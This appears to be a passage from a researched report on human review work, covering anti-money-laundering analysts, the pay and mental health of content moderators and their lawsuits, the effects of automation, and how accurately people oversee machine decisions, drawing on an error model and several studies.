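When HMRC restarted the scheme in March 2026, it restored the early payroll check and gave claimants a month to respond before suspending payments. It opened 50 cases a week at first. By late July it had opened almost 4,100 and closed about 650, and had found the claimant ineligible in almost half of the closed cases. That share may rise if the harder cases again take longest.

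### Budgets and working conditions

A fraud team can also keep its queue short by not looking for suspicious activity. TD Bank's US business did this for years. According to Latham & Watkins' *Landmark Bank Secrecy Act Resolution Signals Increasing Focus*, senior executives enforced a "flat cost paradigm", under which no budget was supposed to grow from year to year. The rule covered the anti-money-laundering team, even as the bank introduced new products and criminals found new methods.

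From 2018 to April 2024, TD Bank did not automatically monitor most cheques, many electronic transfers and some other transactions, according to the Justice Department, as quoted by the legal blog NYU Compliance & Enforcement. These made up 92% of the bank's transaction volume, or about $18.3 trillion. Unmonitored transactions raise no alerts, so they add nothing to a backlog and require no analysts. An outsider comparing alert queues could have thought that TD Bank was coping better than Block.

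The US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) fined the bank $1.3 billion in 2024 after finding that it had wilfully failed to report thousands of suspicious transactions, worth about $1.5 billion in total. Under FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024), the bank admitted only the facts it had already accepted in its plea agreements with the Justice Department. Those facts include long-standing weaknesses in its controls.

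After a regulator steps in, a bank may suddenly need many more analysts. American Banker's *How staffing inadequacies are driving AML troubles* describes banks that hire contractors in bulk to clear their alerts, then let them go once work returns to normal. This reduces the backlog, but the team is as small as before when the next surge comes, and many of the people doing the work have little time to learn it. American Banker reports that some teams have enough staff, but those staff don't know how to use the monitoring tools properly. An analyst who doesn't understand why the system raised an alert can't easily judge whether the suspicion is reasonable.

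Much less is known about the daily work of these analysts than about that of content moderators. The orders against Bank of America and Block describe understaffing and long waits, but not analysts' pay, quotas or turnover. Companies that sell fraud software publish many of the figures on exhaustion and resignations, and they have an interest in presenting manual review as unbearable. Other figures come from security analysts, who look for intrusions into computer networks. They also work through long lists of mostly false alarms, but they rarely have to speak to customers who can't pay the rent.

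Security analysts often use the term "alert fatigue" for the loss of attention that comes from seeing too many false alarms. Fraud analysts plausibly experience it too. In the illustrative bank, each analyst reviews about 31 alerts a day, 27 of which concern honest customers. An analyst who dismissed every alert unread would be right 86% of the time, so a manager who checked only overall accuracy might not notice for a while.

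Quotas could encourage the same habit. An analyst usually has to write up the evidence to report suspected laundering, but may need only a short note to dismiss an alert. If both count as one completed alert, an analyst who is behind at the end of a shift can catch up faster by dismissing the difficult ones. A bank can find some wrongful dismissals by having a second analyst recheck a random sample, but that takes time from the same team.

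## Content moderators: workload, pay and psychological harm

Content moderators also work through long queues under quotas. Many are distressed, and some are ill. It is harder to tell how much of this comes from the posts they review and how much from the way companies pay and manage them.

### What a shift involves

A moderator opens the queue, looks at a post, decides whether it breaks a rule and, if so, selects the rule. *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation* (Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues, 2026) used a simulation of the job based on this procedure, which working moderators described as realistic. The rules covered dead bodies, torture, self-injury and harm to animals, among other things. Some images were easy to classify. Others depended on a detail, such as whether a knife held to someone's neck had left a visible wound.

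*Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (Spence and DeMarco, 2025) reports that moderators often have to decide within 10 to 30 seconds. Lewitzka and colleagues put the daily load at roughly 700 to 2,000 items. At 20 seconds each, 2,000 items would take more than 11 hours, so moderators with that many have to work faster. Long videos make that pace harder to keep. In RMIT's *The Repost* (2026), a former Facebook moderator points out that moderators, unlike ordinary viewers, can't scroll past a disturbing video and have to watch to the end and find exactly where it breaks a rule.

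Much of the queue is spam or other dull material, and the amount of distressing content varies widely between jobs. In *I've Seen Enough*, Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025) surveyed 166 moderators, recruited mainly in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines, who spent an average of three hours a day on potentially distressing posts. For 19 moderators in the Seattle area, the average was 4.7 hours. In a 2023 Christian Science Monitor article, *'They should care about us'*, a former moderator in Nairobi described eight hours a day of such content.

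Companies also score accuracy, usually by having a senior reviewer recheck a small sample of each moderator's decisions. If the target is 95% and the company rechecks 50 decisions a week, a moderator who is right 97% of the time will still miss the target about one week in five by chance. The senior reviewer's decision also counts as correct, even on posts about which reasonable people disagree. When Lewitzka and colleagues tested their more debatable images on volunteers, the share who thought an image broke the rules ranged from about 35% to 89%. Platforms also change their rules, and a moderator who still applies last week's version loses points.

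A moderator who reviews for 5.2 hours a day can decide 31 appeals at ten minutes each, compared with 936 cases at 20 seconds each. Each appeal demands more attention, but the surveys of moderators' health don't separate appeals from faster reviews, so they can't show whether seeing fewer posts for longer is easier to bear.

### Who employs moderators

TikTok has 3,738 moderators for the EU, or about 156 for each of the bloc's 24 official languages if divided evenly. Maltese needs fewer moderators than German because far fewer people post in it, but a team of four loses a quarter of its capacity when one person is ill. Users then have to wait or accept a decision from someone relying on translation software, as happened in TikTok's London office.

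Typically, the platform writes the rules and supplies the software, while an outsourcing firm hires, pays and supervises the moderators. Sama, a San Francisco company with a large office in Nairobi, once did most of Facebook's moderation for Africa, according to *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023). Another firm, Majorel, later took over the work. Even the moderators can be confused about who employs them. Gauthier and colleagues recruited their international sample through contractors linked to a major technology company, yet 52% of the respondents said they worked for neither a technology company nor a vendor.

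Outsourcing lets a platform buy labour where wages are low. Muthoni (2026), in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*, reports that former moderators in Kenya allege they earned about $2.20 an hour while colleagues in other countries earned $18 to $20. Lower living costs explain part of the gap. Base pay in Ghana was lower still, at roughly 40 pence an hour.

Pay can also differ within one office. In Barcelona, the Canadian firm Telus moderated content for Meta until it laid off 2,062 people in 2025, citing the end of its contract. The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026) reports that more than half of them had already taken legal action over alleged pay discrimination based on language and origin. The layoffs also show that outsourced moderators have little job security, since one client's decision can close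 a whole site.

Outsourcing firms often require secrecy. An exit form that former Sama workers filed in court forbids them to discuss the company or their work for five years. Some secrecy is reasonable because moderators see users' private material, and because knowing exactly how they apply the rules would help people evade them. But secrecy can also isolate workers. In the international sample, moderators who had talked about their job with fewer people had more severe symptoms of depression and, among those who had been through a traumatic event, of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). It is unclear whether talking less worsened the symptoms or resulted from them.

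The outsourcing chain also makes it harder to hold anyone responsible for an injury. Meta denies that it employed the Kenyan moderators and argues that nobody can sue it in Kenya. A moderator can sue the contractor, but the contractor does not decide what users post or which posts the platform sends for review.

### What the surveys found

Spence and DeMarco surveyed 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at an international company that serves the entertainment industry. On a ten-question scale of psychological distress, 24% scored in the moderate-to-severe range, and 34% scored high enough to suggest clinical depression. In an earlier, anonymous online survey by Spence and other researchers, the figures were 35% and 48%.

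Self-selection may explain some of the difference, since people harmed by the work had more reason to answer an open survey. But the online respondents were also older and more often European, and they had been moderators for more than four years on average, compared with less than two at the company. The company survey was also biased, because managers passed on the link and it could only reach people who were still in the job. Neither survey had a comparison group.

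In Gauthier and colleagues' international sample, 26% of moderators scored above the questionnaire's threshold for probable PTSD and 48% above the threshold for depression. For their smaller American sample, the researchers added clinical interviews and a comparison group of 26 people who labelled data or gave technical support. The moderators and the comparison group had similar incomes and education.

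| American sample | 19 moderators | 26 comparison workers |
|---|---|---|
| Probable PTSD, by questionnaire | 26% | 15% |
| Current PTSD, by interview | 5% (1 person) | 0% |
| Probable depression, by questionnaire | 42% | 31% |
| Current mood disorder, by interview | 16% (3 people) | 0% |
| Past major depression, by interview | 58% | 27% |
| Moderate or worse physical symptoms, such as headaches | 89% | 50% |
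| Hazardous drinking | 11% | 38% |

Five of the 19 moderators scored as probable PTSD cases on a questionnaire, but interviewers diagnosed only one of them with the disorder. Other surveys that rely on questionnaires may therefore overstate how many moderators have a diagnosable illness, though moderators below the threshold can still sleep badly and have unwanted mental images.

Moderators fared worse than the comparison workers on most measures, but the groups were very small. The paper's statement that moderators were eight times as likely to have a current mood disorder is based on three moderators who had one and no comparison workers who did. Interviewers also rated moderators' PTSD symptoms as more severe, but they rated symptoms only in people whose experiences met the formal definition of trauma. All 19 moderators met it through their work and only one comparison worker did, so the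 definition probably accounts for part of the gap in severity.

The difference in past depression is large, but nobody examined the moderators before they took the job, so some may already have been depressed. Three months later, the groups no longer differed significantly in depression.

### The Kenyan diagnoses and the lawsuits

About 185 former Facebook moderators in Nairobi are suing Meta and its contractors for 25.9 billion shillings, or roughly $200 million. News Central's *Former Facebook Moderators in Kenya Sue Over Mental Health* reports that a psychiatrist, Ian Kanyanya, examined 140 of them and that many still showed signs of PTSD and major depression a year after leaving. According to *Ex-Facebook Moderators in Kenya Sue Meta Over PTSD from Graphic Content*, 81% had severe PTSD symptoms. The Standard's *The human cost of keeping social media clean* reports that at least 40 people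 in the case were misusing alcohol, drugs or medication, and that four had developed an aversion to patterns of small holes after seeing decomposing bodies.

We cannot use these diagnoses to estimate how common PTSD is among moderators, because the people examined had joined a lawsuit over their health and the lawyers needed evidence of harm. The moderators examined had also lost their jobs, which could worsen depression. Still, 81% of 140 is about 113 people, which would be a serious number of injuries from one workplace even if every moderator outside the lawsuit were well.

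The moderators had worked for Facebook between 2019 and 2023, so their diagnoses reflect working conditions that may have changed since. One testified that nobody had warned him about the material at his interview. One of the first videos he reviewed showed militants torturing five men, forcing them to dig their own graves and then killing them. He carried on because he did not want to lose his new job.

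Meta, Sama and Majorel deny the claims and say professionals were on site to look after moderators' mental health. The moderators say they had no dedicated psychiatrists and too little medical cover, around 50,000 shillings (about $390) for some.

The court has yet to rule on these claims. Daniel Motaung, a former Sama employee, brought the first case in 2022, and the larger group followed in 2023. Meta argued that a Kenyan employment court had no jurisdiction over a foreign company, but in April 2023 a judge ruled that the court could hear the case, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya content moderators filed a lawsuit against Meta alleging poor working conditions*. The moderators also won interim orders that their salaries continue, but an interview in Tech Policy Press' *Checking on the progress of content moderators in Africa* alleges that Meta and Sama ignored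 the orders.

A judge later refused to pause the case while Meta went to the Supreme Court (Mwananchi, *Kenyan judge declines to suspend case against Facebook*). In April 2026, the court ordered a Meta director and several people who had given statements for Sama to face cross-examination. The moderators' lawyer told Capital Business that the ruling made a full hearing possible (*FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives*, 2026). In November 2026, the dispute was still open, and a human rights group, The Oversight Lab, was demanding compensation and tighter rules for outsourcing firms (Ngugi, *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health*, 2026).

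Politicians may, however, make companies harder to sue. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya tech workers challenge bill that prioritizes foreign investment over worker rights* reports that 35 workers went to court against a Senate bill. The workers recall that the president promised in December 2024 to change the law to protect Sama from lawsuits.

In an August 2026 case, 30 former Sama workers asked for 3.6 billion shillings (about $28 million). They mostly labelled images and videos to train Meta's AI, including footage from its smart glasses, and they allege that the company gave them sexual and violent material without warning. In Barcelona, the minority union FIST sued Telus and Meta in September 2026 to cancel the 2,062 redundancies, alleging that they were retaliation against workers who had exercised their rights.

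Courts and doctors in Spain have linked moderation to illness in individual cases. Spence and DeMarco cite a Spanish ruling that a moderator's mental illness came from work, and *Secondary Trauma by Internet Content Moderation* (Martinez-Sadurni, Casanovas and colleagues, 2024) describes a moderator with PTSD at a Barcelona hospital. In the United States, Facebook settled with its moderators in 2020. It agreed to compensate them and promised counselling, but the court did not rule on what had caused their symptoms.

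### The material and the job

Disturbing material can upset people even without the other pressures of a moderator's job. In the first of two experiments by Lewitzka and colleagues, 309 people, few of whom had any experience as moderators, judged 32 images in about 35 minutes. They had no quota to meet and no job to lose, yet their anxiety rose and their mood got worse. Many found the images coming back to mind a few minutes later while they read neutral science articles. An experiment this short can't show whether the effect lasts.

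In the company survey, working moderators who saw distressing content every day scored about 4.5 points higher on the 40-point distress scale than those who saw it weekly or monthly. The weekly or monthly group scored almost the same as those who saw it less often. This could mean harm starts only when exposure is frequent. But moderators judged for themselves what counted as distressing, and someone who is already struggling may find more of the content upsetting.

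Gauthier and colleagues found no clear link between symptoms and how many hours a day moderators spent on distressing posts. Most participants spent about four hours or less, perhaps because employers limited it, so the result is weak evidence about people who spend eight. Moderators who thought their employer cared less about wellbeing had more symptoms of depression, in both the international and the American samples. The cause could run either way, because depressed people may judge their employer more harshly.

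The strongest predictor in both samples was how often people had negative thoughts such as "I am a failure". The researchers suggest training moderators to challenge such thoughts, which may well help. But these thoughts are so close to being symptoms of depression that they hardly explain why someone became depressed.

Other jobs can be worse for wellbeing than moderation. Of the 160 moderators in the company survey, 89 had moved there from customer support, and half of those said their wellbeing had improved. Angry callers and strict schedules may be harder on some people than a queue of posts that are only occasionally horrifying. In the American sample, half of the comparison workers had marked physical symptoms, and they drank more than the moderators did.

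None of this evidence separates the effect of quotas or fear of dismissal from the effect of the material. A company could do that by relaxing the quota for a randomly chosen half of its moderators while keeping the queue the same. The experiment would be cheap for a company with thousands of moderators, although plaintiffs could use the results against it in court.

### What automation leaves for people

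Automation could make moderators' average shift worse by removing the easy cases and leaving them with the ambiguous and most disturbing ones. Suppose a hypothetical queue of 1,000 posts has 600 easy, 300 ambiguous and 100 disturbing ones. If software removed all the easy posts, the disturbing share of what moderators review would rise from 10% to 25%.

| | Easy | Ambiguous | Disturbing | Disturbing posts per 1,000 reviewed |
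|---|---|---|---|---|
| No automation | 600 | 300 | 100 | 100 |
| Software decides 500 easy posts | 100 | 300 | 100 | 200 |
| Software also decides 80 disturbing posts | 100 | 300 | 20 | 48 |

The total number of disturbing posts is unchanged in the second row, but a moderator who still has to review 1,000 posts a day sees twice as many of them. If the company halved the quota to 500, each moderator would see 100, as before. The harm therefore depends on whether the company uses the saved time to lighten the work or to employ fewer people. TikTok's EU workforce shrank by 41% between October 2024 and the first half of 2026.

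The third row is closer to Meta's stated plan, which is for AI to take over repetitive reviews of graphic content, among other tasks. That would spare moderators some of the worst material. Software already finds most of it. In the second quarter of 2025, Meta removed more than 20 million Facebook and Instagram posts for violent or graphic content and found 97% of them before any user complained, according to RMIT. But we can't tell from the 97% how many of those posts a person also had to look at, since software can flag a post and leave the decision to a moderator.

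TikTok's procedure supports both sides of the argument because it spares moderators the most obvious gore but leaves them the posts its software is unsure about. Some of these posts require only knowledge of local slang, but others, such as footage that could be either war propaganda or news, are horrible to watch. A good test would follow the same moderators before and after a platform automated more of its queue, but *Wellbeing-Centered UX* (2025), a paper on designing better software for moderators, notes that few studies follow moderators over time.

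Automation can also shift exposure to harmful material onto other workers. People have to label violent images before a classifier can learn to recognise them, and others test whether a chatbot responds safely to dangerous requests. These workers don't appear in a platform's count of moderators. One chatbot tester working for Meta described spending days pretending to be suicidal or a paedophile.

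### Which protections work

Meta lets moderators blur images or view them in greyscale. In their first experiment, Lewitzka and colleagues randomly assigned people to see images blurred, in greyscale or unchanged. All three groups became similarly anxious and had a similar number of unwanted memories. People who saw blurred images reported putting a lot of effort into imagining the missing details, which may have cancelled out any benefit.

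In the second experiment, 365 people chose their own format, as real moderators can. Only 30% chose to blur the images or remove the colour, and they fared no better than the rest. They may have been more sensitive to begin with, so the first experiment is stronger evidence. But that experiment covered only one short session, and a small benefit per image could add up over months.

Other studies are more encouraging. *Mitigating Viewer Impact from Disturbing Imagery using AI Filters* (2023) reported that blurring only part of an image reduced negative feelings by about 26% on average, and 96% of participants could still tell what the image showed. Lewitzka and colleagues describe a trial in which real moderators worked normally for two weeks and then with modified images for another two. Greyscale increased positive feelings among 76 moderators, while blurring reduced them among 37, who found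 it frustrating. Neither changed negative feelings, and the participants may have expected to feel better because they knew their images had changed. Greyscale is therefore a poor substitute for seeing fewer disturbing images, though it is cheap to offer.

The case for limiting exposure is clearer, because distress is higher among people who see such content every day. One way to limit exposure is rotation, which moves a moderator to milder work for some hours or weeks. However, I know of no safe number of hours established in this research, and neither survey tested a limit.

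The same survey suggests that rotation could reduce harm overall, even if the number of disturbing posts stays the same. If moderators who see such posts weekly are no worse off than those who rarely see them, spreading the exposure over more moderators would help those who now face it daily and do little harm to the others.

Evidence for counselling is mixed. In the company survey, moderators who used the wellbeing service had fewer symptoms of secondary trauma (the effects of seeing other people's suffering) but no less general distress. Most said the service made them feel valued or heard, and 40% thought it had improved their mental health. Those who worried about confidentiality were considerably more distressed. Employers can address that worry by keeping counselling records away from managers. They can also make counselling easier to use by counting the time as work, which TikTok's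 London office did not do.

The outsourcing firm TaskUs gives moderators paid time for group sessions on calming the nervous system, handling emotions and similar skills. Savio, Balammal and colleagues, all TaskUs employees, followed 311 participants in *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* (2025). Secondary traumatic stress stayed almost level over about a year, while burnout rose slightly. The study had no control group, so it can't show what would have happened without the sessions.

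The study also lost track of 180 participants who were doing worse on average than the 131 who took a third survey. Based on the averages in the paper, burnout on a scale of 10 to 50 had risen from about 18.0 to 19.4 among the 180 by the second survey, and from 16.9 to 17.7 among those who remained. Some of the 180 had started too late for a third survey, but others may have quit because of the work.

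TaskUs also screens applicants for traits it expects to help them cope. *The cognitive adaptability and resiliency employment screener (CARES)* describes the development of such a test with large samples in the Philippines. Screening might keep vulnerable people out of the job, but it does not make the job less harmful, and it makes the moderators who are hired look healthier in surveys.

Quick psychological fixes have worked poorly. Savio and colleagues cite a study in which moderators looked at cute or awe-inspiring pictures during breaks, and those with more than two years' experience reported higher stress. *No evidence of protection* found that imagining a sheet of bulletproof glass did not reduce the harm either.

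Higher pay and direct employment are fairer, but there is little evidence that they prevent illness. In the American sample, 58% of moderators earned at least $90,000 a year and 42% worked directly for a technology company. Based on a questionnaire, 42% of the American sample probably had depression, compared with 48% of the international sample, where most earned $30,000 or less. The American sample had only 19 people, so the difference amounts to about one person. Good pay can make a harmful job easier to leave by allowing moderators to save, but it can also make leaving harder if other local jobs pay far less. Direct employment would at least make clear who is responsible for an injury, and a large platform has more jobs without graphic content to offer moderators who need a break from it.

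Moderators who fear dismissal can't easily bargain alone over quotas or exposure. Sama dismissed Motaung in 2019 after he led more than 100 colleagues in an organising effort, according to MediaWell's *Meta accused of human trafficking and union busting in Kenya*. In May 2023, more than 150 people who had worked on content for Meta, TikTok's parent company ByteDance and OpenAI formed a moderators' union in Nairobi. A union can demand written limits on daily exposure or counselling that continues after a contract ends, but it has little leverage if the platform can move the work elsewhere. In Barcelona, the main unions negotiated the redundancy package that FIST now wants the court to cancel.

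## How well people judge when they review machine decisions

Someone who reviews a machine's decision can correct a mistake, miss it or make a new one, so adding a reviewer does not always lower the error rate. The effect depends on how often the machine is wrong, how often the reviewer actually checks the decision, and how well the reviewer judges.

### A model of errors after review

Let e be the share of cases the machine gets wrong, a the share in which the reviewer follows the machine without checking, and q the chance that the reviewer judges correctly when they do check. The unchecked cases keep the machine's error rate and contribute a × e to the total. In the checked cases only the reviewer's own mistakes remain, which adds (1 − a)(1 − q). The sum simplifies to

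error rate after review = e − (1 − a)(e + q − 1).

Review lowers the error rate only if q is greater than 1 − e, so the reviewer has to be right more often than the machine. Suppose a reviewer judges 90% of the cases they check correctly:

| | Machine alone | Reviewer checks 20% of cases | Reviewer checks 80% | Reviewer checks all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General pool | 5% | 6% | 9% | 10% |
| Strong appeals | 40% | 34% | 16% | 10% |

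If a person who errs 10% of the time reviews the general pool of decisions by a machine that errs 5% of the time, reviewing more diligently adds more errors, because the person's judgment replaces the machine's. The same person is very useful on appeals. If TikTok's automated decisions really are 97.6% correct, moderators who recheck a random sample would have to be right more than 97.6% of the time to improve it.

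The model assumes that reviewers check right and wrong decisions equally often. Review works better if they can sense which decisions look odd. In the general pool, suppose the reviewer accepts 80% of the right decisions without checking them, but only 40% of the wrong ones. The error rate then falls to 4.2% instead of rising to 6%. If the machine's mistakes are unusually convincing and the reviewer accepts 95% of them without checking, the error rate rises to 6.7%.

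In the model, reviewers are also equally accurate on right and wrong decisions. In practice, a reviewer may make the same mistakes as the machine. Among 1,000 checked cases from the general pool, 50 are wrong. A reviewer who corrects 60% of those and wrongly changes 2% of the other 950 fixes 30 decisions and introduces 19 errors. If the reviewer has learned the same incorrect reading of a rule that the machine applies, and so corrects only 30%, they fix 15 decisions and still introduce 19 errors.

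Counting errors treats them all as equally bad. A bank might reasonably accept a few more small frauds to unfreeze one family's account, so a review can be worth having even if it increases the total number of errors.

### Following the machine, or ignoring it

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested for it in 2,784 people recruited online. They checked figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables of companies' greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers had written the figures themselves, so they knew which were wrong. Each participant saw ten tables. The last seven counted towards the results, and four of those came with a wrong figure.

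Participants handled about two-thirds of the suggestions correctly. Accepting every suggestion would have been correct 43% of the time, so their review helped. But few organisations would use a system that is wrong more than half the time. If the reviewers' accuracy stayed the same, their review would worsen the output of any system that was right more than about 67% of the time.

Participants caught some kinds of mistakes far more often than others. They noticed 82% of misspelled numbers and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that broke one of the definitions in the instructions, even though the definitions appeared at the bottom of every screen. Only 21% of participants accepted a correct figure that looked wrong to anyone who didn't know a technical distinction. Moderators mostly apply definitions, so the low detection rate for definition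 errors is worrying and matters more than the high rate for misspelled numbers, although trained moderators know their rules better than these participants knew theirs.

In a study by Beck and colleagues, half the participants, chosen at random, had to type in the right value whenever they rejected a machine's suggestion. They rejected fewer suggestions and let more errors through, which the researchers present as a warning. But they also rejected fewer correct suggestions, and their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others. Extra paperwork for rejections pushes reviewers towards the machine's answer. This helps or harms depending on how often that answer is right, and it would be a bad idea for appeals.

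A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no difference, perhaps because it was only 75 pence. Whether the first three suggestions were all right or all wrong didn't matter either. Attitudes to AI mattered more: people who were sceptical of it caught more errors and were more accurate overall. However, sceptics also rejected more correct suggestions, and they had an advantage in this experiment because most of the suggestions were wrong. If only 5% had been wrong, the more trusting participants might have been more accurate.

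The European Commission's research centre tested professionals and found that they often ignored the AI. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first had 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany do timed sums and play a game in which they could repay a loan or keep the money. They used the results to train AI systems to predict who would perform well. Then 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking each chose one "applicant" from each of 12 pairs of these participants, and earned more if they chose well. Some decided alone, some with a "fair" AI that disregarded gender and nationality, and some with a "generic" AI that favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

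The researchers warned the last group that relying on the generic AI might lead them to discriminate, but the warning did not change how far people followed the AI. Without AI, the professionals had slightly favoured women. With the fair AI, that preference disappeared. Those who used the generic AI did not filter out its bias, and they favoured men and discriminated against Italians.

EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's own summary, reports that overseers were "just as likely" to follow either system. They followed neither consistently, choosing an applicant only about 55% of the time even when the AI rated that applicant two grades higher. Most would have earned significantly more by always following its recommendations. Gaudeul and colleagues call this reluctance algorithm aversion. In the model's terms, both a and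 q were low.

They also conclude that people followed the generic AI more when it matched their own preferences. The statistical results are less clear, because the professionals' stated preferences influenced their choices equally with either AI and with no AI. Even so, an average reviewer can override good advice and also be swayed by the bias in bad advice.

*Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says* (Norton, 2026) describes people following AI much more often. The task may explain some of the difference. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington experiment in which participants chose three of five candidates to interview. The four qualified candidates had equal credentials, and someone with no strong reason to prefer any of them loses nothing by taking the AI's suggestion. Moderators are in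 much the same position when they review ambiguous posts.

### Rare violations and rushed reviews

People are also more likely to miss things that seldom come up. In a laboratory experiment, *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for a tool among other objects. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Some of this was haste. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that misses became much less common when people could take back their last answer, which suggests that they had been pressing "no" out of habit. Radiologists also miss more in some conditions. In a 2013 study by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, they missed 12% of cancers in a test set where half the cases were positive, and 30% when the researchers slipped similar cases into the ordinary clinical workload.

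These percentages may not apply to moderators, who usually judge a whole post instead of searching for one object in a cluttered picture. The effect would matter most in random samples. In the earlier example of 10,000 posts with 15 graphic ones, reviewers who missed 30% would find only ten or eleven, and the platform would report a prevalence of about 0.1% instead of 0.15%. Someone rechecking a machine that is right 95% of the time is in a similar position, because they end up agreeing with it in nearly every case.

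Time pressure also makes reviewers rely more on the machine. Beck and colleagues cite research from 2022 in which people stuck more closely to an AI's initial suggestion when they had less time to decide. Their own participants spent 48 to 71 seconds on each table, more than twice as long as the London moderators had for a video. They spent no longer on wrong suggestions than on right ones (54 seconds against 55). Slower participants were somewhat more accurate after the researchers adjusted for other differences, but they also changed more figures that had been right.

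The task took about nine minutes, which is too short to test fatigue. A moderator in the seventh hour of a shift may do considerably worse, and a quota gives them little chance to recover.

Suppose that a reviewer who has three minutes for each strong appeal actually checks 80% of them and judges 95% of those correctly. With one minute, the reviewer checks 40% and judges 85% of those correctly. The error rate rises from 12% to 30%. At $20 an hour, with 65% of paid time spent reviewing, the longer review costs $1.03 more per appeal, or about $5.70 for each error it prevents. That is more than the $2 the platform gained from restoring the small seller's video, so a platform that counts only its own costs and gains would choose the shorter review, even though the platform and the seller gained $22 together.

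### Second opinions

Trained reviewers often disagree. In 2024 the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to rule on difficult moderation cases, considered a video of a speech in Pakistan's parliament. Meta's software had flagged the video 45 times as possible incitement to violence. Two human reviewers then reached opposite conclusions. Meta's specialists decided that the video broke no rule, and the Board agreed.

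The rate at which reviewers disagree sets a minimum for their error rate. If each case has one correct answer and two reviewers disagree on 18% of cases, at least one of them is wrong in each of those cases, so their average error rate is at least 9%. Agreement doesn't show that they are right, because both may have made the same mistake. When several people check the same machine's suggestions, the suggestions can sway them all the same way, so Beck and colleagues warn that measuring quality by agreement may overstate it.

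A second opinion is most useful when the second reviewer doesn't know the first one's answer. Suppose each reviewer would catch 70% of errors alone. If they work independently, together they catch 91%. If the second reviewer sees the first verdict and accepts it without checking 60% of the time, they catch only 78%. Beck and colleagues tested principles from survey research, where one worker checks how another has classified an answer. The checker saves effort by agreeing, gives the benefit of the doubt to someone who seems competent, and assumes there must be a reason for an odd choice.

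Agarwal and colleagues suggest having people re-judge a sample of successful appeals without knowing how they ended. This would reveal reversals that the platform should not have granted. But reviewers who share a rulebook are not fully independent, even when the first answer is hidden. They could all misread the same rule, and this check would not catch it.

### Quality review at the Board of Veterans' Appeals

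The best real-world test of a second review is the random quality check at the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, mentioned earlier, though it covers human decisions rather than a machine's. Full-time lawyers checked the selected drafts, and if they found a legal error, they wrote to the judge, who could correct the draft before it went out. Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019), in *Quality review of mass adjudication*, used records of nearly 600,000 cases to compare drafts that had this check with drafts that had not. Because the selection was random, the two groups should have been otherwise alike.

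The check did not reduce the number of cases sent back, and it had no appreciable effect on how many veterans appealed to the court above. The lawyers on the team were an elite group, so lack of skill probably does not explain these results. Ho and colleagues blame the programme's purpose. The team was supposed to correct errors, but it also produced the accuracy rate that the Board reported to Congress, and every error it recorded lowered that rate.

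*New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, reports that the Board put its accuracy at 91% to 95%. The Board reached these figures by counting errors very leniently. When veterans appealed decisions that the review team had passed as error-free, the court sent back nearly three-quarters of them. A rate that high is hard to reconcile with careful checking, even though appealed cases are not a random sample.

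If 94% of drafts passed, as the published figure says, the lawyers asked for changes in about six of every hundred. Even if every memo had worked perfectly, they could have prevented at most six returned cases per hundred drafts. Judges may also have taken more care with all their drafts because they knew any of them might be checked, a benefit the comparison would miss. But they had little time to do so, since about 90 judges decided some 50,000 cases a year, or more than two each per working day, and another 425,000 were waiting.

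David Ames, who co-wrote the study, had run the review office and came to suspect that its work was not benefiting veterans. He thought the lawyers could have been reducing errors instead of producing what amounted to an arbitrary number. The Board has kept its quality checks. A later audit by GAO, the US government's audit office, found that the Board still had not fully assessed the underlying causes of its common errors.

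### Green's case against relying on overseers

Weak review can do harm even when it changes no decisions, according to Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan. His *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) examines 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. The policies depend on people being able to do this, but Green argues that the evidence suggests they can't, because overseers often override good recommendations and accept bad ones. Requiring oversight still makes a flawed algorithm look safe, so an agency can adopt it without fixing it. When something goes wrong, the blame falls on the employee who approved the decision rather than on the people who bought or built the system.

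Much as Green would predict, Britain's tax authority stressed that employees, not software, had suspended child benefit, even though it had dropped the early payroll check those employees needed. Public trust can make matters worse. *Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that people initially trust a decision more if a person takes part in it, but that trust is undeserved if the person merely approves what the software decides.

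Green would replace this reliance on individuals with what the article calls institutional oversight. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one and produce evidence that its proposed human oversight works. The public would then have a say. In the model's terms, the agency would have to measure a and q before relying on them.

Some reviewers appear to have real discretion and use it well. Züger and colleagues interviewed 19 experts on consumer lending in Germany, ten of them employed by lenders. The banks' software there rates each loan application green, yellow or red. Yellow applications go to a risk analyst, who can decide largely independently of the software. One adviser described a man who had accepted a severance payment and would start drawing his pension in ten months. The payment easily covered the gap, but the software classified him as having no income.

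Such cases show that a person can have relevant information that the software lacks, but not that overrides are right on average. Another interviewee complained of colleagues who refused good customers because someone else in the same industry had once defaulted. The study did not compare loan outcomes, and people who work in lending have reason to value their own expertise.

Another reply is that Green's evidence applies most strongly to people who watch a stream of recommendations, nearly all of them correct. Appealed decisions contain more errors, and the user can point to what the machine overlooked. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) argues that being part of a decision and overseeing it are different roles, which lawyers and engineers often confuse. Evidence that people do badly in one role does not establish how they would do in the other.

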